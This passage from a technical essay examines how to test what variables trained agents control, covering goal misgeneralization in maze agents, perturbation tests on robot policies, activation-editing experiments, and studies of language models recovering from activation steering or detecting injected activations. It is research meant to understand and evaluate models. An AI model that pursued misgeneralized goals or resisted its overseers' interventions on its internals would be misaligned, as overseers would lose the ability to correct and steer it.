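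Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to pursue the color rather than the shape.

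Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the same kind of choice on a much larger scale. They trained 298 maze agents to seek objects of a given color and shape, some in two stages with different goals. They then placed every agent in mazes with each of 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. In an analysis of 108 of the agents, scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7 percent of the others. Preferences from the first training stage often survived the second. Shape mattered more than color, the opposite of what happened with the gem, so it is hard to guess which feature an agent will pursue.

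These results are good evidence about which of two things an agent heads for. But in the maze experiments the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches an object, so an agent that would wander off a moment later produces the same record as one that would return every time someone moved it away.

### The behavior of the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mouse networks in detail. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, the usual kind of layer for processing images. During training, the cheese appeared anywhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right.

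Besides editing the network's activations, the team recorded its behavior in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. A statistical model predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The model used the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork helped predict the outcome even after the model accounted for the number of steps, although the mouse can't walk through walls. In some mazes, the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

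So testing a single maze could have led someone to conclude that the mouse wants cheese, or that it wants the corner, depending on the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. But the prediction is far from perfect, and a choice at a fork doesn't show how the mouse would respond if something interfered with its progress.

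The network has no memory and sees the whole maze in every image, so if an experimenter moves the mouse mid-episode, the network responds exactly as it would in a new episode starting from that square. Moving the mouse is still useful because ordinary episodes start in the opposite corner and may never bring it to that square. An agent with memory may respond differently because it can continue with a plan that the displacement has made useless.

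*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle and represents a plan of its route in its activations. When the experimenters added a wall that blocked the best route, the agent could change its plan. When they removed a wall to open a better route, it changed its plan in some levels but not others. The paper conjectures that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. If so, the agent could prefer short routes and still fail to take the shortcut.

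### Moving things during an episode

Since 2025, most experiments of this kind have used robot arms, often in a set of simulated household tasks called LIBERO. Many of the policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from a reward, but the test works the same way on any frozen policy.

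These models can depend heavily on where objects were during training. In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several of them after swapping the positions of objects before the episode. OpenVLA's success rate was 97.2 percent when only the wording of the instruction changed, but 0 percent when the objects were swapped. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 95.8 percent to 20.8 percent. A policy that fails this badly may be repeating a memorized path, or may be trying to reach the object but lack the skill to do so from the new position.

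*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) has the design closest to the test. It runs each episode twice from the same start, with the same random seed and actions up to a chosen moment, then changes one thing in one run, such as the position of the target or the camera. Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, report that these changes lowered the success rates of 14 policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. They also cite an average drop of 26.5 points from mid-episode changes in another benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026).

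The pairs of runs in *LIBERO-MAX* lack only a third run, in which the robot repeats its actions from the undisturbed run after the change. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of undisturbed runs and 70 percent of disturbed ones. That 20-point drop doesn't show how much the policy corrected for the change. If the repeated actions succeed in 5 percent of disturbed runs, the change would have lowered success by 85 points without any correction, and the policy recovered 65 of them. If the repeated actions succeed in 70 percent, the policy recovered nothing.

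*RARM* (2026) trains policies by reinforcement learning with a reward model that estimates progress from a single demonstration, and compares them with policies trained with other reward models. Partway through each episode, the experimenters moved the robot's arm in a random direction, and they varied the size of this disturbance.

| Displacement of the arm | Success with RARM | Success with TemporalOT |
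|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 22.6% |
| 5 cm | 90.9% | 18.6% |
| 10 cm | 78.9% | 15.8% |
| 20 cm | 48.2% | 14.1% |

The policies trained with RARM clearly recovered from most of the smaller displacements, unless the arm would have succeeded without correcting for them. But success rates are a poor measure of how strongly a policy corrects. At 20 centimeters, the RARM policies kept half of their original success rate and the TemporalOT policies kept 62 percent, but that doesn't mean the TemporalOT policies were better controllers. They may have succeeded only on the easiest tasks, where a displacement did little harm.

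The fall at 20 centimeters may have happened because the arm ended up in a position from which the policies had never learned to move, so it also doesn't show that they stopped pursuing the task. To check this, the experimenter can start from the same displaced position and give the policy an easier version of the task, for example with the object right beside the gripper. If the policy fails at that too, the original failure is weak evidence about its goal.

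Grant and colleagues avoided part of this problem by building the recovery into their system. A language model writes a plan once, and a camera system then locates the objects again before each action. With the plan fixed, the robot completed 60.0 percent of trials in which the experimenters moved objects by 10 centimeters mid-episode. The designers know why the robot follows a moved object, so the experiment measures how well their feedback loop works.

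All of these experiments disturb the robot before it reaches a result. Zhang and colleagues also undid results the robot had already achieved. In one task, a person moved a block before the robot grasped it, took it away while the robot was carrying it, and put it back in the starting area after the robot had placed it and was withdrawing its arm. Their policy, PRTS, picked the block up and placed it again. In another task, people removed one of three gears from a finished assembly, and the robot put it back. The older model π0 largely continued its fixed sequence of movements. π0.5 could follow a block that moved before the grasp, but when someone undid a finished task, it often behaved as if the task were still complete.

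Those observations come from only about five trials per task, with no table of successes. The repeated placement also has a simpler explanation. The people returned the block and the gear to where they had started, which is where the policy had learned to begin the task. A policy that picks up any block in the starting area would also repeat the placement, even if it had no tendency to keep the block in its final place. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by moving the placed block a few centimeters off its target instead of all the way back.

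### Pushing throughout an episode

A steady disturbance can defeat an agent that recovers well from a single one. *REAP* (2026) tested both kinds on a system that uses a trained policy to plan how to rearrange cylinders on a table. The system compared the table with what it expected and could replan once if they differed. Among the episodes in which it replanned, it recovered from 85 to 100 percent of failed grasps. But when every placement missed its target by a random amount, it recovered in only 55 to 60 percent of episodes for typical errors of 2 millimeters, and 7 to 19 percent for errors of 5 and 10 millimeters. The comparison is somewhat unfair because placement errors can recur after the system has used its one chance to replan. Still, an experimenter who had tried only failed grasps would have greatly overestimated how well the system keeps objects in place.

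Perturbation suites for simulated robots often include steady pushes but do not measure recovery. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, a companion paper to *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) applied the eight perturbations described earlier to the 21 controllers of a simulated running animal. Each of the 168 trials began with 14 normal episodes, and the perturbation started in the fifteenth. An alarm monitored four measures of how well observations, actions and outcomes predict one another, and went off if any of them moved more than three standard deviations from normal.

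The alarm detected 89.3 percent of the perturbations, while an equivalent alarm on the reward detected 44.0 percent. Part of that advantage comes from using four measures, any of which could set off the alarm. Each measure alone detected between 69 and 73 percent. Hafez and colleagues did not run a dedicated check for false alarms.

Detecting a change is different from measuring recovery. A controller that holds its speed by pushing harder against a force changes its actions, so good control may itself set off the alarm. The reward may stay normal because the controller canceled the force, or because a force of 5 newtons was too weak to matter. The experimenter could distinguish these cases by comparing the agent's speed with a replay baseline.

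### When more is always better

The running animal raises another difficulty. Its reward increases with forward speed and decreases with effort, so there may be no speed that the controller is trying to hold. Suppose, for simplicity, that

speed = effort + push

reward = speed − c·effort²

where *c* is the cost of effort. The reward is highest when its slope with respect to effort is zero, so 1 − 2c·effort = 0, and therefore

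**effort = 1 / (2c)**

The best policy makes the same effort whatever the push, so the push has its full effect on speed in either direction and the stability factor is 1. The test correctly shows that the policy isn't controlling its speed, but it would be wrong to conclude that speed has no influence on what the policy does.

If each additional unit of speed brings less reward than the last, the best policy works harder when something slows it down and eases off when something speeds it up, which looks like weak control of speed. A forward push that alone would carry the animal faster than it normally runs can distinguish this from real control. Suppose the animal normally runs at 10 units of speed and the push alone would carry it at 12. A policy that holds speed at 10 would have to brake, while one that always benefits from more speed never would. The suite used by Hafez and colleagues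 lists pushes of two strengths along the direction of running, but not the same pushes reversed.

A quantity that an agent maximizes is easiest to mistake for a controlled variable when the environment limits it. If someone drags the CoinRun character back from the end wall, it should run to the wall again, as if the wall's position were its reference value. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, so the character could move farther in the favorable direction. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the agent wasn't trying to stay there, at least when it could go farther.

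These agents also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an experimenter who took the reference value from it would have wrongly predicted the policy's behavior.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent trained to open chests, each of which uses up one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An experimenter could test which variable it controls by giving it more keys in the middle of an episode. An agent that keeps three keys in reserve would stop collecting, while one that collects as many as possible would carry on.

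Distance to a target doesn't have this problem. It can't be negative, so minimizing it is the same as controlling it with a reference value of zero.

### A protocol for the maze agent

We can apply the test to the mouse with two candidate variables, the path distance to the cheese and the path distance to the top right corner. These distances are easy to calculate because the maze generator leaves exactly one route between any two squares. All the results in this example are invented.

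The experimenter selects 100 mazes in which the cheese is 8 squares past the fork, the corner is 12 squares past it on the other branch, and the undisturbed mouse goes to the cheese. When the mouse reaches the fork, the experimenter moves it 4 squares toward the corner. The cheese is now 12 squares away instead of 8, and the corner is 8 away instead of 12. Moving the mouse back before the fork would be useless, because it would add the same amount to both distances.

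Because the disturbed mouse moves one square per step, it stays 4 squares behind its undisturbed copy until the copy reaches the cheese. The experimenter therefore allows 30 steps and records which destination each mouse reaches first.

| Change at the fork | What moves the mouse | Cheese | Corner | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Policy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse 4 squares toward the corner | Policy | 84 | 10 | 6 |
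| Mouse 4 squares toward the corner | Recorded actions | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mouse 4 squares toward the corner | Random moves | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Mouse 4 squares toward the corner, cheese hidden | Policy | 3 | 90 | 7 |
| Cheese 4 squares farther away | Policy | 91 | 5 | 4 |

The replayed actions and the random moves show that the mouse wouldn't have got back to the cheese by luck. When the experimenter hides the cheese, most mice go to the corner instead, so the recovery depends on seeing the cheese. The six mice that reached neither the cheese nor the corner may have been lost, so the experimenter should count them separately from the ten that went to the corner.

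With the recorded actions, the mice bump into walls and end up about 12 squares from the cheese, which gives an average squared distance of 144. Under the policy, 84 mice end at distance 0, 10 at distance 20 and, if they never left the square where the experimenter put them, 6 at distance 12. The stability factor is therefore

**144 / ((84 × 0² + 10 × 20² + 6 × 12²) / 100) = 144 / 48.6 ≈ 3**

This factor is low for a policy that fully recovered in 84 of 100 cases. The ten mice that went to the corner account for 82 percent of the remaining squared distance, so the factor is informative only alongside the list of destinations.

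The same calculation gives an identical factor for the path distance to the corner. The cheese and the corner are 20 squares apart, so on every square between them the two distances add up to 20. A mouse that returns to the cheese also returns to a distance of 20 from the corner. Displacing the mouse therefore can't rule out the odd possibility that it is keeping itself 20 squares from the corner.

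Moving the cheese can tell the two candidates apart, because it changes only one of the distances. When the experimenter moves the cheese 4 squares farther from the corner, 91 mice follow it and end up 24 squares from the corner. If they had been keeping the corner 20 squares away, they would have stopped 4 squares short of the cheese. The mice changed their distance to the corner although nothing had disturbed it, so the experimenter can rule out that distance as the controlled variable in these mazes.

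The experimenter then repeats the procedure in 100 mazes where the undisturbed mouse goes to the corner. When the experimenter moves the mouse 4 squares toward the cheese, it returns and goes to the corner in 72 mazes, takes the cheese in 23 and reaches neither in 5. When the experimenter moves the cheese 4 squares farther away, the mouse still goes to the corner in 97 mazes. In these mazes, the mouse controls its distance to the corner, but it sometimes goes to the cheese when the cheese is nearby.

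Depending on the maze, the mouse controls its distance to the cheese or its distance to the corner against displacements of about 4 squares. Larger displacements would probably make the mouse return less often. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse is less likely to choose cheese that is farther away, so a large displacement may change which goal it pursues. A mouse that heads straight for the corner after a displacement has probably switched goals, while one that walks back and forth has probably lost its way.

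The experimenter also needs to compare path distance with straight-line distance, which affected the mouse's choices. They can look for mazes in which the displacement shortens the straight-line distance to the cheese but lengthens the path. A mouse that is reducing the straight-line distance should then move toward the cheese and get stuck in a dead end.

So far, the protocol has tested only whether the mouse recovers lost progress. To test whether it would stay at the cheese, the experimenter would have to let the episode continue after the mouse arrives. But the training episodes always ended there, so the network has never had to act from that square. If the mouse leaves, it may just be responding to an unfamiliar image.

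A steady push avoids that problem. For example, the simulator can move the mouse one square away from the cheese after every third step. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese then gains 2 squares every 3 steps, and needs about 18 steps instead of 12 to cover 12 squares. A push after every step would be too strong to be useful, because the mouse could at best stay where it is.

### Calibrating the test on hand-built agents

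A wrong verdict from this protocol about a trained agent would go unnoticed, because nobody knows what the agent controls. A hand-built agent can serve as a check, because its controlled variables are known. *High Performance on Atari Games Using Perceptual Control Architecture Without Training* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2022) describes a later version of the game player mentioned earlier, which reached best scores of 862 in Breakout, 21 in Pong and 203,261 in Video Pinball.

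The agent has four control loops, one above another. The top loop controls the distance between the paddle and the ball, with a reference value of zero. Its error sets the reference value for the loop that controls the paddle's direction of movement. That loop in turn sets the reference value for the paddle's position, and the lowest loop controls the button presses. Each loop has one adjustable gain, which Gulrez and Mansell set to 1.

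An experimenter could shift the paddle by 20 pixels mid-rally and check that the test identifies the sideways distance between paddle and ball. The test should reject the vertical distance, because the paddle can't affect it in Breakout, and the score, because the agent doesn't receive it. The paddle's position follows the ball over a whole rally, so it isn't steady, but a lower loop controls it from moment to moment. The test should therefore give different results on different time scales, as it did for the soldier pointing at a helicopter.

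The experimenter can also check the measurements by changing the program. If they set the reference value to 10 pixels instead of 0, the test should show the paddle 10 pixels to one side of the ball. Raising the gain of the top loop should raise the stability factor, as long as the loop stays stable. Reversing the sign of the top loop's output should make the paddle move away from the ball, and the test should show no control.

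A blind trial would be the most convincing check of the test. One researcher would build 20 versions of the agent. Some would control different variables, some would control nothing, and some would only play back recorded moves. Another researcher would run the test without knowing which version was which. Counting the correct and false identifications would give the test an error rate, which it currently lacks for artificial agents.

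Noise in the published agent's output could upset such a trial. Gulrez and Mansell added strong noise when the game got stuck, for instance when only one or two bricks were left, and the agent often lost a life as a result. The experimenter should switch the noise off or leave those periods out.

The test could work on hand-built agents and still fail on trained ones. This hand-built agent receives the distance to the ball as a ready-made number and has a separate error signal at each level, and a trained network may have neither. An intermediate step would be to train a network to imitate the hand-built agent from images of the game. The training data would have to include rallies in which something knocks the paddle away from the ball. The hand-built agent keeps the distance small in ordinary play, so a network trained only on such play might never learn to correct a large one.

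## Disturbing a network's internal activations

Besides moving a robot or its lamp, an experimenter can change the signals inside the policy. Adding a number to an activation is easy, but interpreting the result is harder because the effect on the outcome depends on which part of the control loop the activation belongs to, and the parts are not labeled.

### Where a perturbation enters the loop

We can work out the possibilities with the thermostat. Add a bias *b* to the perceptual signal, so that the controller receives q + b instead of q:

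output = G(r − q − b)

q = output + d

Putting the first into the second and collecting the terms in *q* gives

**q = (G(r − b) + d) / (1 + G)**

Extra heat added after the controller has computed its output enters the equation in the same place as *d*, so the loop cancels most of it. A bias on the perceptual signal moves the room the opposite way by nearly its full amount, as the lamp beside the sensor did. A change in the reference value moves the room with it. At a gain of 30, adding 3 degrees at each place has these effects:

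| Where the 3 degrees are added | Change in the room | Change in the perceptual signal |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Perceptual signal | −2.9 | +0.1 |
| Reference value | +2.9 | +2.9 |

The equation contains *r* and *b* only as the difference r − b, so making the sensor read 3 degrees too low has the same effect on the room as turning the dial up by 3. Disturbing the room wouldn't show which change was made, because d/(1 + G) of the disturbance remains in both cases. Similarly, an edit that gives an agent a false belief and an edit that gives it a new goal can produce identical behavior.

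An edit that doesn't affect the outcome is also ambiguous. It may have changed the output of a tight control loop, which then canceled the change, or it may have changed something the loop doesn't use. The experimenter can check whether the rest of the output shifted to compensate.

### Telling a false belief from a new goal

The last column of the table suggests one way to distinguish a false belief from a new goal. A thermostat with a faulty sensor heats or cools the room until its reading is back near the old setting, but after someone turns the dial, the reading settles at a new value. Similarly, if the experimenter can read the network's perceptual signal at a point after the edit, the signal should stay nearly the same for a false belief and move for a new goal. Finding that signal in a network is difficult.

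Multiplying a signal is more informative than adding to it. If the experimenter doubles the perceptual signal, the output becomes G(r − 2q), and therefore

**q = (G·r + d) / (1 + 2G)**

In a room temperature control loop with a gain of 30, an outside disturbance of 10 degrees normally changes the room's temperature by 0.32 degrees. Doubling the perceptual signal reduces that change to 0.16 degrees. Doubling the reference value changes the room's temperature, but the disturbance still shifts it by 0.32 degrees. An experimenter can therefore double a pattern of activations suspected of carrying the perceptual signal, disturb the environment, and check whether the disturbance has less effect than before. This assumes that the experimenter knows which level of activation counts as zero, and that the extra gain doesn't make the loop unstable.

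An agent also tends to use a belief for several purposes. A thermostat's display shows the wrong temperature if the sensor is faulty, but not if someone has only changed the setting. If an edit to the warehouse robot makes it stop 2 meters short of the bay, the experimenter can check whether the robot also misreports its position or misjudges its distance from other objects.

If the network has a memory, new evidence can also help show whether an edit changed the agent's belief or its goal. An agent that wrongly represents a parcel on an empty shelf may correct the error when it arrives and sees that the shelf is empty, but an agent that has acquired the goal of visiting the shelf has no reason to leave. The edit has to be brief, because repeating it at every step would restore the false belief as fast as the agent corrected it.

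### Editing the maze network

Mini and colleagues made their edits about halfway through the mouse's network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. They visually identified 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was, and replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the fork 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, plus something else that affects behavior less.

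Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. The mouse was harder to steer to targets far from its usual route to the top right corner.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each square. The average over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. The difference compounds with each step, so on a 20-step path the chance of going straight to the target is 1 in 6,000 with the first edit and 1 in 1,400 with the second. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also carry the cheese's location.

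One objection is that these channels encode only where the cheese is, not the goal of reaching it. If so, the edited mouse still pursues cheese but is mistaken about its location. The redirected paths can't distinguish a changed goal from a mistaken location, because the loop equation predicts the same outcome in both cases.

A second edit partly supports the objection. Mini and colleagues ran the network with the mouse at the starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference in activations a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork. In some mazes, though not all, the mouse then behaved as if the cheese were invisible. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Adding the vector had no effect.

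The results fit a signal meaning "cheese here" better than a general desire for cheese. Removing such a signal hides the cheese from the network, and doubling it makes no difference once the network has detected the cheese. A general desire shouldn't depend on where the cheese is, and strengthening it should make the mouse seek cheese more often.

The "top-right vector" is harder to classify. The team computed it by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and taking the difference in activations. Adding it drew the mouse toward that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. They suggest the vector raises the corner's priority. It could also make the network respond as though the path were there.

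Whether the cheese channels carry a belief or a goal also depends on which control loop we mean. If the controlled variable is the distance between mouse and cheese, with a reference value of zero, the cheese's location is part of what the mouse perceives, but if it is the mouse's own position, the cheese's location is the reference value. The soldier pointing at a helicopter has both loops, since what he sees of the helicopter sets the reference value for his arm. If a network uses the cheese's location only to go there, "the mouse thinks the cheese is here" and "the mouse is trying to get here" may describe the same activations.

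The distinction between editing a network's belief and editing its goal would have some testable meaning if the network used the cheese's location in two ways. Suppose engineers trained a mouse to approach cheese in mazes with blue walls and avoid it in mazes with red walls. Editing its belief about the cheese's location should change both the place it approaches and the place it avoids, while editing its goal should make it avoid the real cheese in a blue maze.

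### Looking for goals in two other agents

Similar edits failed on an agent trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. The agent had about 5 million parameters and a memory of past observations. Researchers trained linear probes on its activations to predict which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation, because the agent's situation often makes the best next action obvious. When the researchers added the probes' directions to the activations, the agent didn't switch goals.

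Changing the parameters worked better. The researchers retrained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the retrained parameters into the original. The original agent then did about as well on the new task as the retrained copy. They concluded that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and found no sign of long-range reasoning that they could redirect to a new goal.

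That would fit an agent whose reference values are spread across its parameters, with no separate signal to edit. But the probes could find only linear patterns. The transplants show that a small change can install a new behavior, but not how the original agent represented its old ones. The scores also don't show whether the altered agent would return to its new task after an interruption.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closer to separating belief from goal by reading the belief directly. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time toward a goal. The researchers trained a nonlinear probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The probe got about 70 percent of the cells right and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares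 of their true positions.

If the model pursues the goal but represents the grid inaccurately, its wrong moves should be right on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9 percent of them were. This figure needs a baseline, because there are only four possible moves, and a random wrong move will sometimes be right for a goal that is a square or two away from the real one. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (about 87 percent against 82.5 percent), so the probe must have missed some of the information the model used.

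The researchers then tried to change the model's internal representation of the grid. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer, at any of the three they tried, never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying every layer at once did change it. In 144 control runs, which used pairs that called for the same move, the move never changed.

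Copying every layer at the positions of the grid's symbols is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, so it reveals little about how the model uses the information. The 456 failures are more informative. The simplest explanation for them is that the other layers still carried the original map, which would look like resistance to a disturbance even if nothing in the network detected or corrected the edit.

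### Compensation without feedback

Some networks respond to internal damage. A language model computes each token (a word or part of a word) in a forward pass, a single run through its stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next token.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a language model responds when one layer's contribution is removed. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays. They then replaced the output of one attention layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens, with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer increased its support for the correct answer. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the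 replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

The signal travels only forward, so a later layer can respond to the damage but can't correct an insufficient response. There is therefore no feedback loop, although McGrath and colleagues describe part of the response as a negative-feedback effect.

An experimenter can tell a forward-only compensator from a control loop by weakening the part that makes the correction. Suppose each removes 95 percent of a disturbance, the compensator by subtracting 0.95 of what it measures and the loop by having a gain of 19. If we halve the strength of both, the compensator leaves 52.5 percent of the disturbance. The loop's gain falls to 9.5, so it leaves 1/10.5, or 9.5 percent. The loop also opposes disturbances that enter after the correcting part, which the compensator lets through,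 because the loop senses the result.

A network's output can stay steady without any compensation. In a toy model, McGrath and colleagues show that if a later part always subtracts exactly what an earlier part adds, deleting the earlier part leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter could mistake this for compensation.

Later research suggests that such corrections are a normal part of how many language models work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they scaled a layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer's reversal grew roughly in proportion. The next layer removed changes completely in some directions but amplified them by about half in others.

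When someone steers a model by adding a direction to its activations, the next layer may remove much of that direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this as one reason why effective steering can require up to ten times a feature's highest normal value, although they didn't test that explanation. An experimenter should therefore measure how much of an edit remains a few layers later. Otherwise, if the edit fades before it can disturb anything, the experimenter could mistake the lack of effect on behavior for control by the agent.

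### Language models that recover from steering

A language model acts in a closed loop when it writes more than one token, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. It can therefore correct its own mistakes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections while steering a model off topic.

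Researchers gave five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet or calculate a probability. They took steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many latents, which often correspond to recognizable topics. For each question, they picked an unrelated latent and added its direction to the activations at every token. They adjusted the strength for each latent so that the first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the answers and split them into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again.

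One experiment steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions while it explained probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and started over. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, even though the steering continued throughout.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8 percent. The other four models stayed below 1 percent. Without steering, the models never started again in 7,892 answers, so the steering caused the restarts. Directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6 percent, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

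Recovery was most common when the steering was slightly weaker than the calibrated strength. With stronger steering, the text broke down into repetition.

#### What triggers a restart

The model might detect the disturbance in its activations, or it might detect only that its text has gone off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had the model continue them with the steering off.

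| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, steering off | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering on throughout, same prompts | 2–3% | about 50% |

The off-topic text alone was enough to trigger a restart. The comparison exaggerates the difference in how often restarts happened, because the team needed long off-topic openings and so left out answers in which the steered model had corrected itself early. The difference in success is harder to explain this way.

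Steering probably interferes with the correction because it disturbs the loop in two places. It pushes the text off topic, and it may also make off-topic text look more relevant when the model reads it back. Suppose steering pushes the text off topic by an amount *s* and hides a fraction *c* of that amount from the model. With a reference value of zero, the perceptual signal is q − c·s, so the bias is −c·s, and the equation gives

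**q = s(1 + cG) / (1 + G)**

At a gain of 10, the loop leaves 9 percent of the push uncorrected if the perceptual signal is accurate (c = 0), and 55 percent if steering hides half of the push from that signal. If steering hides all of it, the loop corrects nothing, however high its gain.

#### Staying on topic afterward

Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, those sentences may keep it on topic without further resistance. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues scored the text after the restart in 447 recoveries. It averaged 54.5. When they instead gave the steered model an unsteered, relevant opening of the same length, its continuation averaged 30.4. With no opening, it averaged 8.7. Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

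The other half may come from something inside the model that opposes the steering, or from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger reminder than an ordinary relevant passage. Selection may also contribute, because an episode counted as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, while the new continuations were not filtered this way.

#### The search for a mechanism

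The team then found 26 latents that respond differently depending on whether an answer matches its question. Setting these to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while setting random latents with similar activity to zero gave a rate of 4.2 percent. This is fairly good evidence that the 26 latents contribute to recovery. In a check on 20 new questions, recoveries also fell, from 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, but the check was too small to add much evidence.

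The evidence that these latents are the loop's error signal is mixed. On average they were 4.4 times as active during off-topic text as in answers that needed no correction, and their activity fell after a restart. But about half of them showed no clear difference or were more active when the answer was on topic, and removing either this group or the rest lowered the recovery rate on the new questions. The team therefore doesn't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

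Instructions had a much larger effect. When instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7 percent of answers, up from 7.4 percent, and recovered in 14.8 percent, up from 3.8 percent. About half of its restarts helped, with or without the instruction. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

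### How far these experiments meet the test's conditions

The candidate controlled variable is the answer's relevance to the question. McKenzie and colleagues disturbed it throughout each answer, using many latents at a range of strengths, and compared the results with a large set of undisturbed answers.

However, the team didn't measure what steering would do without any correction. The model's first attempt is a poor substitute for that measurement, because the model may already be counteracting the steering without saying so. The scoring also missed answers that drifted back on topic without the model announcing a correction. The team tried another scoring method that included these answers, but dropped it when a human rater disagreed with many of its judgments.

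The control that the experiment did measure was weak. Llama-3.3-70B's steered first attempts averaged about 26 points, 65 fewer than the average of about 91 for unsteered answers across the models. Even if every recovery had gained 75 points, as in the probability example, recoveries in 3.8 percent of answers would have raised the average by less than 3 points. The announced corrections therefore canceled less than 5 percent of the disturbance. With the instruction to get back on track, the same calculation gives about 11 points, or 17 percent.

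The restarts are the model's own actions, but the software that chose each token may also have helped the model stay on topic. To prevent endless repetition, the software penalized tokens the model had already used, and that penalty alone could push the text away from the steered topic. Rerunning the experiment without the penalty would show how much it matters.

The experiment with off-topic openings partly covers the step of blocking the system's senses. It shows that reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, but not that reading it is necessary. The experimenter could test this by preventing the model from attending to its own off-topic words while leaving the steering on. If restarts still occurred, the model would have to be detecting the steering some other way.

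The model may be keeping its answer relevant, or it may be opposing any topic that appears with unusual strength. Steering it toward body positions while it answers a question about yoga would distinguish these two possibilities. A model that controls relevance should carry on, because body positions belong in the answer, but one that opposes unusually strong topics should still correct itself.

### Models that detect an injected activation

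Other researchers have asked models directly whether something has been added to their activations. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers took particular care to ensure that the model couldn't answer by reading the text. They injected a concept into the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then asked it about the injection. The model wrote nothing while the injection was active, so it had no off-topic text of its own to read.

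A "yes" to such a question is weak evidence by itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) repeated the usual experiment with small models and added control questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection raised the score for "yes" on those questions too, and this general shift toward "yes" accounted for all of the apparent detection.

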